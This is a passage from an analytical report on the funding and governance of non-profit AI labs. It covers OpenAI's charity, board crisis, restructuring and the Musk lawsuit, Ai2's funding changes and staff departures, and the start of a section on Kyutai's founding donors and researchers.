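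In 2019 OpenAI expected that success would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed to investors and staff. The non-profit would then own almost all of that value. If the company did very well but fell short of this, the non-profit might get nothing, because investors and staff would be paid first.

### A charity with $14 million

The charity's tax returns show that it did little after the move, which cut its expenses from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. It reported that its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million that year. In October 2024, investors valued the company it controlled at $157 billion.

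In the return, the charity evidently assigned little or no value to its claim to profits above the caps. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that tax forms are poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI serves its mission, which also depends on whether its products serve humanity. That is fair, but the forms are good evidence that a research charity had become a small grant-maker with a very valuable subsidiary, and that the public could no longer follow the research spending through the charity's returns.

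### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had shrunk from eight directors to six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman resigned within hours. By Monday morning, Microsoft had announced that it would hire both men to lead a new research team. By then, OpenAI's staff were also signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about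 770 employees eventually signed.

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned the decision. But the directors needed staff to keep the company running, and the staff could leave. Employees had owned equity since 2019, and many were about to sell some of it in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If OpenAI collapsed, that equity would be worth very little. Altman's return would save both their jobs and the sale. Many employees probably also admired Altman and thought the board had treated him unfairly, so we can't tell how many signed the letter calling for his return because of the money.

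Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible by promising all of them jobs and saying it would match their pay. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to look for work separately, and some would have waited to see what the others did. Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board, as Sacra notes, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so it could have carried on much of the work with the same people. The purple box bound investors to accept losses for the sake of the mission, but it did not stop them from hiring the staff.

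The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They told Microsoft only minutes beforehand and had no permanent successor ready. They named the technology chief, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later, after she sided with Altman. Sutskever then signed the staff letter and said he regretted his part. According to that letter, the directors told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This was defensible as a statement of a charity's duties, since the directors owed nothing to shareholders. But employees who had heard no concrete accusation against Altman were unlikely to find it persuasive.

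Toner gave the directors' side on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also accused him of giving inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he had relied heavily on material from Murati and thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

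OpenAI's account of Altman's removal rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board commissioned and summarised in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The old board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. He rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary.

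Both accounts describe a board that no longer trusted Altman, and the lawyers accepted that it was entitled to act on that. The accounts differ mainly on whether his conduct justified removing him. OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it got their seats through the deal that brought him back, so their summary can't settle the question. Toner gives specific examples, but she also had an interest in defending her own decision.

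The episode left investors uneasy that a charity's board could remove the person they were backing. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reports that questions about governance persisted throughout Altman's later fundraising.

### The 2025 settlement

In September 2024 the press reported that Altman planned to end the non-profit's control of the company and take equity worth billions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. Under Delaware law her office represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, worked with her because OpenAI has its headquarters in his state.

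In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the non-profit's control of the company. The non-profit would stay in control, and the company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. OpenAI said the capped-profit structure was complex and had suited a time when one AGI project looked likely to dominate. It also said public benefit corporations were now standard among rivals such as Anthropic. Ordinary shares are also much easier to sell to investors.

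The attorneys general dropped their remaining objections on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft's share as roughly 27 percent and the combined share of investors and current and former employees as 47 percent. The table compares the new arrangement with the old one.

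| | 2019 structure | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's share of the returns | Everything above the caps | 26 percent of the shares, plus a warrant |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Control of the company | Charity's board, through the general partner | Foundation alone appoints the directors and may remove them |
| Declaring AGI | Charity's board | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration |
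| Rule on safety | The Charter comes before returns | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security |

Whether the charity got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI owed its investors and staff under the old caps, which it had negotiated in private. The charity would have received whatever remained after those claims. At a company value of $500 billion, its 26 percent stake was worth more than that remainder only if the claims exceeded $370 billion. At $5 trillion, the claims would have to exceed $3.7 trillion. The exchange therefore probably helped the charity if OpenAI does moderately well, and hurt it if OpenAI has the extraordinary success that had justified the cap. The reported 20 percent annual rise in the caps complicates this, because the investors' claims would have grown too.

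The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, gives back some of that upside. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of nearly 17 percent a year. OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant additional equity". Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to help check whether the terms were fair, and did not object to them.

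Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the safety conditions, which go further than ordinary company law. When OpenAI Group's directors decide on safety and security, they must ignore shareholders' interests rather than balance them against others. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

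On matters other than safety and security, the directors may weigh profit in the usual way. The conditions cover publishing research only through the Charter, whose principles, including its reservations about publishing, the company must still apply. The Foundation can use the company's research and models for its own work, but Delaware did not require OpenAI to share them with the public.

The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors also looks weaker in practice than on paper, because the two boards are nearly identical and directors who serve on both would have to overrule or dismiss themselves. The Foundation has eleven directors, including Altman, and OpenAI planned for everyone but Kolter to serve on both boards at first. Delaware required at least two directors to sit only on the Foundation's board within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work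 at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026, according to the Foundation's website. He may be the second director to serve only there, though OpenAI's own description still presents meeting the requirement as a promise.

The settlement gave Microsoft better protection against the charity. Previously, the charity's board could end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. An expert panel must now confirm the declaration, though Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirms AGI or 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). The two companies also agreed that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud supplier, though OpenAI promised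 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit to enforce the founding promises could have undone much of this. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let his main claim go to trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports. She called the evidence unclear, but noted Musk's claim that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations had come without conditions and that the lab had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

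The trial opened in Oakland in April. On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but the judge adopted its finding. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had obviously stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The jurors never reached the charitable-trust claim or Microsoft's alleged part in it, because the verdict form required them to stop once they had answered yes on the time limits. OpenAI therefore can't cite the verdict as approval of the conversion.

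Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but could not do so at once because other claims in the case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By October she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. An appeal would also be difficult because when Musk learned enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Fortune reported that the judge had made this point herself.

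Musk's competition and advertising claims are still open, as are OpenAI's counterclaims against him. Gonzalez Rogers doubted the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments. MLex (2026) reported that on 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) gives the trial date as 15 March 2027. None of these claims would decide what OpenAI owed its early donors.

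### The Foundation's money

On the day of the settlement, the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of more capable AI. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending towards the $25 billion. News reports called this a pledge to grant $1 billion, which is slightly firmer than Taylor's wording.

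The plans include research on Alzheimer's disease, open health datasets, biosecurity, protections for children who use AI, and independent testing of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, moved over to lead the work on resilience. Jacob Trefethen joined to run the medical programme from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants. Some of this work will produce public goods, such as data that any researcher can use, but Taylor's programmes do not include an open AI lab like the one OpenAI's first donors paid for.

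The grants that can be counted are much smaller. The Foundation's People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the Foundation named 163 more groups that would share $50 million. These grants are unrestricted, and recipients need not use OpenAI's products. They total $100 million, about 0.08 percent of the stake's value in October 2025. The Foundation's total spending is probably higher, because it has also announced work on health data, voice technology and weather-dependent farming. The year that Taylor set runs until March 2027.

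Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", given OpenAI's resources. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also points out that most of the $130 billion exists on paper. The Foundation can't spend shares in a private company until someone buys them. This explains the slow start better than the amount the Foundation plans to give. An ordinary grant-making foundation with $130 billion would have to distribute about $6.5 billion a year, more than six times what Taylor promised. The Foundation is exempt from that rule if it counts as a public charity, as Ellen Aprill argues it does.

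The Foundation could sell shares without losing control, because it appoints directors through special voting rights that no other shareholder has. A stock-market listing would make the shares much easier to sell, so the Foundation would have less reason to give so little. According to Fortune, Musk's defeat could remove an obstacle to a listing.

### Did OpenAI abandon its mission?

Critics say that OpenAI took gifts meant for a public research lab and used them to start a private business. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI answered that the petitioners seriously misunderstood its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. When the restructuring was complete, Taylor (2025), in *Built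 to benefit everyone*, called the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever and stressed that the non-profit remained in control.

OpenAI has a very strong financial case. The charity's shares were worth about a thousand times what donors had given it by 2019, and no plausible fundraising campaign would have raised nearly as much. If the mission is to benefit humanity by any suitable means, a foundation that can spend tens of billions of dollars on medicine and safety could well do more good than a lab with a budget of $50 million a year.

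But donors were also told how the charity would pursue that mission, and little of that plan remains. The charity stopped doing its own research in 2019. That year OpenAI still said it was focusing exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to build safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. It now sells one of the world's best-known products. It has removed the cap on investors' returns and agreed that Microsoft may use models built after AGI. The mission statement is broad enough to permit all of this, so it is a weak test of whether OpenAI has been faithful to its donors.

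The non-profit's control over the company is harder to judge. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control is "illusory", since there is no evidence that the non-profit has ever imposed its values on the company. The old board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but three of the four directors who voted for the dismissal lost their seats. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024, and The Decoder reports that departing researchers warned that the company was growing at the expense of safety.

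The 2025 conditions fix some of what went wrong. Kolter's committee can block a single release without dismissing anyone, and the attorneys general now have specific written commitments to enforce. A dispute over one model would give the staff less reason to revolt than the loss of their chief executive did. But if the committee blocked a major product for months, employees' shares would again lose value, and rival companies could still offer them jobs.

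## The Allen Institute for AI after its founder, 2018 to 2026

Ai2 continued to rely on donations, most of them from Paul Allen's fortune, after OpenAI's founders decided in 2019 that donations could not pay for the research they wanted to do. By the end of 2025, Ai2 was publishing some of the most open language models in the world. By May 2026, the core of the team behind those models worked for Microsoft, and Ai2's main funder was reportedly changing what it would fund.

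### From Allen's estate to a foundation

Allen died in October 2018. His company Vulcan had paid for Ai2 from the start, and his estate later took over, according to GeekWire. The handover was gradual, since GeekWire's *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO of Allen Institute* still described Vulcan as the main backer in 2023. Ai2 was looking for other funding by then, and its start-up incubator had just raised a $30 million investment fund, but the lab still depended almost entirely on contributions in 2024.

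Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a Seattle foundation created under instructions Allen left. It launched publicly in August 2025 with $3.1 billion. Its first chief executive was Lynda Stuart, a physician and scientist who had led the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. GeekWire reports that the Fund had a mandate to spend at least $500 million over four years on bioscience, the environment and "AI for good".

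The Fund's promised minimum averages $125 million a year across all three fields, and Ai2 alone spent $145.4 million in 2024. An annual payout of 5 percent of the Fund's assets would be $155 million. Supporting a lab that big would have left little for anything else, unless the Fund spent its capital or received more money.

The Fund will probably receive more money, because Allen directed that the proceeds from his sports teams and other assets go to philanthropy, and GeekWire expects the Fund to oversee a large portion. The National Basketball Association approved the sale of the Portland Trail Blazers in March 2026, at a reported value of $4.25 billion. The Seattle Seahawks went on the market in February, and ESPN expected them to sell for more than $9 billion. If the Fund received half of those two sums, it would roughly triple in size. In September it named Jane Dietze of Brown University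 as its first chief investment officer (Bishop, 2026, *Tech Moves*).

Ai2 had few reserves of its own while it waited. Land, buildings and equipment made up most of its net assets at the end of 2024. The rest would have covered about six weeks of spending, or somewhat longer if the lab had borrowed to buy the equipment.

### Who sits on the two boards

Jody Allen, the founder's sister, leads his estate, chairs the Fund's board and sits on Ai2's. In May 2026 the Fund's other directors were Allan Jones, a former president of the Allen Institute (the separate bioscience institute that Allen founded); Tom Daniel, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington; and Nancy Peretsman of the investment bank Allen & Company. Steve Ballmer, the former chief executive of Microsoft, joined the board when it was formed in 2022 and left in March 2026.

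Ai2's chairman, Bill Hilf, also had ties to the Allen fortune. An older list, AI2's *Board of Directors*, describes him as chief executive of Vale Group, the new name for Vulcan. It also includes Ana Mari Cauce, then president of the University of Washington; Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist there; the investors Hope Cochran and Steve Hall; and Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division. Ali Farhadi later joined the board as Ai2's chief executive.

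Ai2's board was legally separate from its funder but not very independent of it. Jody Allen was on both sides of any decision about Ai2's budget, and the chairman who explained the lab's position to the press in 2026 had worked for the estate. Such ties are not unusual for a charity with one founding family.

### What Ai2 built under Ali Farhadi

Farhadi took over on 31 July 2023 (AI2, 2023). He had sold Xnor.ai to Apple and then led machine learning work there. Under him, the lab became known mainly for its Olmo, Tülu and Molmo model families.

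Olmo is a series of fully open language models that Ai2 trains from scratch. The lab also releases the tools it uses to evaluate them. The first Olmo came out in early 2024. The second followed that November, and Ai2 called it the best fully open language model to date.

The Tülu project worked on post-training, which turns a raw text-predicting model into a useful assistant. Nathan Lambert, who led this work, describes Tülu 2 in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as the first public model with 70 billion parameters to make good use of direct preference optimisation. In this method, developers mark the better of two answers to each question, then adjust the model to make the better answers more likely.

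In the autumn of 2024, the Tülu 3 team took the base version of Meta's Llama 3 and tried to beat Meta's own post-training. The Tülu 3 paper gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to a method for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. Ai2 published the data, code and recipes, so outsiders could study how Llama became Tülu, though they still could not see what Meta had trained Llama on.

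Molmo models take in images as well as text. Ranjay Krishna, a professor at the University of Washington, led their development, and Ai2 released weights, training data and code for them.

Ai2 released Olmo 3, the last major Olmo release before the departures, on 20 November 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* describes it as an open "model flow", meaning that Ai2 published every stage of development and the data behind it. The models had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 first trained them on about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers, code and mathematics, then on a much smaller set of high-quality text, and then on long documents. Post-training produced one version that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly.

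Training the larger model took about eight weeks on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to roughly $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. The reasoning version was trained on about a sixth as much text as Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. It came close to Qwen 3 overall, doing about as well on competition mathematics but worse on science questions. An update in December, Olmo 3.1, added more reinforcement learning.

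Lambert wrote that Ai2's models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with others of the same size, and that the lab had been too slow to react to reasoning models in 2025. He thought the best of Ai2's work was useful as research infrastructure, because published recipes let researchers elsewhere study very specific questions about training. He heard many graduate students at one leading university say they were building on Olmo. Qwen 3 scored higher, but its training data is not public, so it is less useful for this kind of research.

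The lab did applied work too. In April 2025 Ai2 and Google Cloud (2025) committed $20 million to the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of cancer centres for which Ai2 leads model development. Ai2 also built software for conservation and climate research. The Fund later reportedly preferred applications, which were already one part of Ai2's work.

### The $152 million award

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an award to Ai2 to build open AI models for scientists, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia over five years. The project, called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), also supports teams at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico and the University of Hawaii at Hilo. NSF justified the award by saying that the rising cost of AI research had outgrown the budgets of university labs and federally funded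 researchers.

Only part of this is clearly cash. NSF's $75 million is grant money, from a programme that pays for research infrastructure. When NSF and Nvidia announced the company's $77 million, neither said how much was cash and how much was equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of contributing "state-of-the-art infrastructure", and the project's computing cluster runs on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, so a large part is probably equipment. If so, the gift cost Nvidia less than $77 million, since the company presumably makes its chips for much less than it charges, and Ai2 can't use that part of the gift to pay salaries.

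The award averages about $30 million a year, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024, and some of it goes to the partner universities. Because it is a project grant, it could keep Olmo going for several years but could not replace the core funding from Allen's fortune. It would also do little to strengthen Ai2's status as a public charity, because NSF's $15 million a year, though it counts in full as public support, is only about 7 percent of the lab's 2024 revenue.

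### Resignations and a new funding process

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 told its roughly 200 staff that Farhadi was stepping down and would leave the next day. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was also leaving. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive, as he had after Oren Etzioni's departure in 2022. Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, which would put the start of their talks around September 2025, soon after the Fund's public launch.

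Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf also said that every programme planned for 2026 had full funding and that the NSF and Nvidia project would continue.

Later in March it emerged that Farhadi, Lebrecht, Krishna and Hanna Hajishirzi were going to Microsoft. Hajishirzi was the bigger loss for Olmo, since she co-led the project and was a principal investigator on the NSF award. The week before, she had represented Ai2 on a panel about open models with Huang at Nvidia's conference. All three professors kept their posts at the University of Washington. They joined the Superintelligence team, which Microsoft had formed in November 2025 to build its own advanced models and reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

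People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with funding based on proposals. They expected future support to favour real-world uses of AI over building open-source foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). A spokesperson for the Fund responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the Fund's broader strategies were still under development.

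The statement about the mission is easy to accept, because a tool for cancer research fits the mission given in Ai2's *About us*, "Building breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems", as well as a language model does. The claim about the work is more doubtful, because core funding had let the lab change its plans. Lambert recalls that his team had planned to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, but got a slim chance to train a bigger model and took it. A lab that has to propose its projects in advance would find such a change much harder, particularly if the funder prefers something else.

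By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff were working at Microsoft. The new names were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, and GeekWire said the group included the core of the Olmo effort. Microsoft confirmed that they were working on the Superintelligence team's core mission and on post-training. An Ai2 spokesperson called the moves "a small number of departures". Ten people are only about 5 percent of the staff, but a lab can't easily replace the people who know how to run its largest training jobs. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Farhadi had risen to lead the Superintelligence team by August.

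Lambert left in June and now runs Trillium Labs, a new non-profit. He wrote that it was clear after Olmo 3 that changes were coming, and that he never managed to get another big post-training project started. He did not blame colleagues who went to companies, and had come very close to joining one himself. But he thought Ai2 still had plenty of resources for important research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its funder had abandoned it.

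The Fund's chief executive, Stuart, also left during this period. Her last day was 8 May, nine months after the public launch. She wrote that the foundation would have "different leadership" for its next phase, and a spokesperson for the Allen estate said that leaving was her decision. Nobody gave a reason. Liz Carey, the head of finance and operations, and Marc Malandro, the head of programmes, took over temporarily. Ai2 and its main funder therefore both had interim leaders while they were working out how the Fund would pay Ai2.

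### Ai2 since the departures

In an interview on the lab's website on 1 May, Clark said that open models remained fundamental and listed four planned areas of work: the science of how AI models behave, tools for scientific discovery, robotics, and the environment. Much of the work in the first area would come from the NSF project. The project's cluster, near Austin, Texas, began operating the same month, and the cloud company Cirrascale managed it. Noah Smith, a University of Washington professor who leads the project, stayed at Ai2.

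Clark also said that Ai2's projects showed "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". By Lambert's account, its language model projects had not shown this even before the departures.

Clark was still interim chief executive in or after August, according to AI Engineer's *Open AI research and independent AI publishing*. None of the news items Ai2 listed from August to November announces a permanent successor. Hilf had said the board wanted somebody with scientific depth, experience running a non-profit and a passion for open science, and had admitted that the combination was rare.

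The lab has kept publishing at a good pace. The main releases in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* include a web-browsing agent (April), a model for controlling robots (June) and a model that predicts how objects will move (July). On 30 November the lab began what Ai2 called a week of fully open releases. The table compares the recent models with Olmo 3.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
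| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | General language model |
| AstaBrief | October 2026 | 8 billion | Writing scientific reports with citations |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Studying how language models learn |
| DR Tulu 2 | December 2026 | 4 billion | Searching for information and reporting on it |
| Molmo 3 | December 2026 | 4 and 8 billion | Understanding images, especially in three dimensions |

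The recent models are much smaller than the larger Olmo 3 model, and most have a narrow purpose. The five base models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* are the closest to a new Olmo. The lab designed them for researchers with modest compute, so they suit the students Lambert met, but they are too small to succeed Olmo 3 as a general assistant.

Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* calls that model fully open, which is true only of Ai2's part of the work. The lab started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* (2026), and Alibaba does not publish that model's training data. Ai2 contributed a cheaper way to train research agents. Each training run for the previous version had cost about $5,000 in search fees. For the new one, Ai2 collected web pages beforehand and built a simulated search environment, so the model could practise without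 search fees. With 4 billion parameters, DR Tulu 2 matches models about 100 times larger at search-based research.

Molmo 3 is the best evidence that a small lab can still do first-rate work. In Ai2's tests, reported in ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6*, the larger version estimated distances in a three-dimensional scene correctly 76 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored below 60 percent. Gemini was better at matching points between images and on some tests of outlining objects, and Molmo 3 was slightly worse than its predecessor on long videos. Ai2 released the weights, data and code. Molmo 3's advantage seems to have come from 11 specially prepared datasets, which cost far less than the computing for a frontier model.

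Ai2 may still be pursuing larger language models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less computation to run than their size suggests. The lab would have little reason to build such software for models the size of Olmicro.

New money has mostly gone to applied science. On 4 November Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, announced a three-year grant to Ai2 for climate research, worth about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, according to Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*. The project builds on NeuralGCM, a Google weather model that uses physical equations for large-scale air movements and AI for smaller processes such as cloud formation. Ai2 will connect NeuralGCM to an ocean model so that it can project the climate decades ahead, and plans to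 release the models and training code. Including the credits, the grant is worth less per year than 2 percent of the lab's 2024 spending.

### High costs or a funder's choice?

Hilf attributed Farhadi's departure to cost. He told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace with companies was the best use of philanthropic money.

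He is clearly right about the largest models. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on them, and the Fund's entire capital was $3.1 billion. The people who left also seem to have wanted more than Ai2 could offer, whoever funded it. Farhadi wrote that Microsoft would let him explore what becomes possible when AI is "built from within a frontier ecosystem". Farhadi might well have left even if the Fund had promised another five years of core funding.

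But Ai2 had never built models at extreme scale, so the cost of doing so can't explain why it would stop building models like Olmo 3. The final training run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model cost less than 2 percent of what the lab spent in 2024. The full cost was certainly several times higher, because it included salaries, failed experiments and data preparation, but donors had been covering it. If GeekWire's sources are right, the Fund could have kept supporting models of this size but preferred to spend its money on applications. GeekWire later reported as fact that the new funding process had contributed to the departures.

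A release from Abu Dhabi is further evidence that open models can be large. In September 2026 the research institute IFM published six fully open models, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The largest has 375 billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as Olmo 3. The release is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI, whereas Ai2 depended on a foundation that also had to pay for bioscience and environmental work.

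The case against the Fund has gaps too, because it rests largely on unnamed sources and the Fund has not published any decision to stop paying for language models. The Fund's objection, if it has one, seems to be to general-purpose models rather than to openness. It supports a project at the Allen Institute that will build open AI models and datasets for designing biological systems, described in the institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. Ai2's language-model researchers are also working with the Allen Institute. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a postdoctoral job, at $159,650 a year, adapting models such as Olmo to data on Alzheimer's disease.

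The most likely explanation combines the two. High costs made it pointless for Ai2 to try to match frontier models, and the Fund then seems to have decided that general models well behind the frontier were not the best use of its money. A different donor could reasonably have decided otherwise, since those models gave outside researchers something that companies did not. Ai2 had no endowment that would have let it overrule its funder. Hilf's assurance of full funding covered only the programmes planned for 2026, so the new process will probably matter most from 2027.

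## Kyutai in Paris: three donors and a small research team, 2023 to 2026

Kyutai, a lab in Paris best known for its speech models, began with a fixed sum from three donors rather than yearly support from a single family. By September 2026 several of its founding researchers had started a company with investment from the same three donors, and the lab had opened a commercial arm.

### Nearly €300 million

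Xavier Niel, Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt launched Kyutai on 17 November 2023 at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. Niel founded the telecoms group Iliad, Saadé runs the shipping company CMA CGM, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

Iliad and CMA CGM promised €100 million each. Berthelot and Patel (2023) reported in *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* that Schmidt did not disclose his contribution. Filloux (2024), in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine*, puts it at a third of €300 million. But Kyutai's chief executive, Patrick Pérez, told Paris councillors in September 2024 that the official total was close to €300 million and the real one was lower (transcript in Ville de Paris, *Audition #20 La recherche sur l'IA a Paris*, 2025). If he was right, Schmidt gave less than €100 million.

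How much the donors have paid is harder to establish. In its launch press release, Kyutai (2023) described nearly €300 million as "already invested". Berthelot and Patel wrote on the same day that the two companies "will" invest their shares, and *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* (Paquette, 2026) describes a promise to invest €300 million by 2027. The money was therefore probably due in instalments, but none of these accounts gives the amount Kyutai had received by a particular date.

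Pérez said the gifts would not recur. He told the councillors that the lab had enough for "a certain number of years", but that the money would run out sooner if it bought much more compute. He had already started looking for other donors. Kyutai's position was the reverse of Ai2's. It could expect several years of funding without having to request a new budget each year, but nobody had promised to fund it afterwards.

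### Legal form, board and advisers

In September 2024 Kyutai was a *fonds de dotation* (endowment fund), and Pérez said it was preparing to become a *fondation reconnue d'utilité publique*, a status that requires the state's approval.

French law requires a *fonds de dotation* to have a board of at least three people and lets the founders appoint the first members. Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, or their organisations, could therefore choose Kyutai's first board. The lab's press release names the chief executive and the scientific advisers but no board members, so it does not show whether anyone on the board is independent of the donors.

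The three advisers were Yejin Choi, a professor at the University of Washington who had also worked at Ai2; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has since founded the company AMI Labs; and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. They seem to have had no power over the budget. They were to review the lab's work once or twice a year, according to a rough copy of TechCrunch's launch report at techcom.pages.dev.

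### Six researchers from industry

Kyutai presented six founding researchers at the launch, all of whom had worked for American technology companies at some point.

| Researcher | Came from | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Pérez (chief executive) | Valeo, a French car-parts maker | Computer vision, including at Microsoft Research |
| Alexandre Défossez | Meta | EnCodec, which compresses audio, and MusicGen, which generates music |
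| Edouard Grave | Apple and Meta research labs | Co-led Meta's first Llama language model |
| Hervé Jégou | Meta | Faiss, a widely used library for searching large datasets |
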